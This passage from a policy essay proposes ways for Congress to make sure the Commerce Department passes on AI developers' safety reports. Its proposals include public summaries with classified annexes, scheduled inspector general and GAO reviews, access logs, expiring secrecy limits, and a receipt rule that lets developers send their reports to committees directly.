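This would also limit the damage if a member or aide leaked a report, since most recipients do not need the few pages that would help an attacker.

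The senators' request for an unclassified reply with a classified annex is a sensible model for regular reports. Officials might move anything embarrassing into the annex, so the law should list what belongs in the public part. It could require officials to state how many filings arrived, how many were late, how long staff took to read them and how many times Commerce decided not to notify Congress. The annex could name the companies.

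In September ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations told senators that neither the public nor lawmakers had "meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do. They asked for mandatory, independent audits of AI models, but those audits would not show what an agency did with developers' reports.

A law could require the Commerce inspector general to review the filing system every year and GAO to do so every two or three years. Both can already start such a review, and the Moran bill's exemption from public-records requests would not stop them. With a fixed schedule, nobody would have to risk antagonizing the department by choosing to start a review, and reviews would continue even under a committee chair who did not want them. GAO is losing staff, so Congress would have to fund the work.

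Reviewers also need good access logs. The Moran bill requires procedures to protect the reports and lets Commerce share them with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but it does not require a log. A useful log would record copies sent elsewhere and files that a visitor read on an employee's screen, which GAO could not reconstruct at the Treasury.

### When the agency stays silent

The Moran bill would let Commerce fine a developer up to $2 million for each day it broke the reporting rules, but it provides no penalty if the Secretary tells nobody in Congress about a report. Congress could make part of the department's budget depend on the department certifying each year that it had sent every notice on time, but an official who had misjudged a report could sign the certificate in good faith.

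Expiry dates put more pressure on officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding of danger. The same idea could apply to secrecy within Congress. Commerce could restrict a report to the party leaders, chairs and ranking members for 60 days, after which every member of the relevant committees could read it unless the Secretary signed new reasons. Those reasons should go to the whole committees, whereas the covert-action rules send them only to people who already know the secret. An expiry date on the reporting duty itself would be riskier, because the overseers would lose the reports if Congress failed to renew the duty.

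The hardest objection rests on the president's power to control national security information. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court traced that power mainly to the Constitution, not to any statute. Presidents have cited it when signing laws that require them to inform Congress, and a future president could do the same here. But Egan concerned a shipyard worker's security clearance, and the Court left room for Congress to make its own rules. The president's claim would be strong for the NSA's classified benchmark and for advice inside the White House, but much weaker for a company's description of its own accident.

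That difference could help Congress when an agency fails to pass on a report. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which would not normally include a developer's own copy of its report. A law could require the committees to send the developer a receipt whenever Commerce passed on its report. If no receipt arrived within, say, five days of the deadline, the developer would have to send its copy to the committees directly. Commerce would then gain little by withholding the report, and a president who wanted to hide it would have to stop the company from obeying the law.
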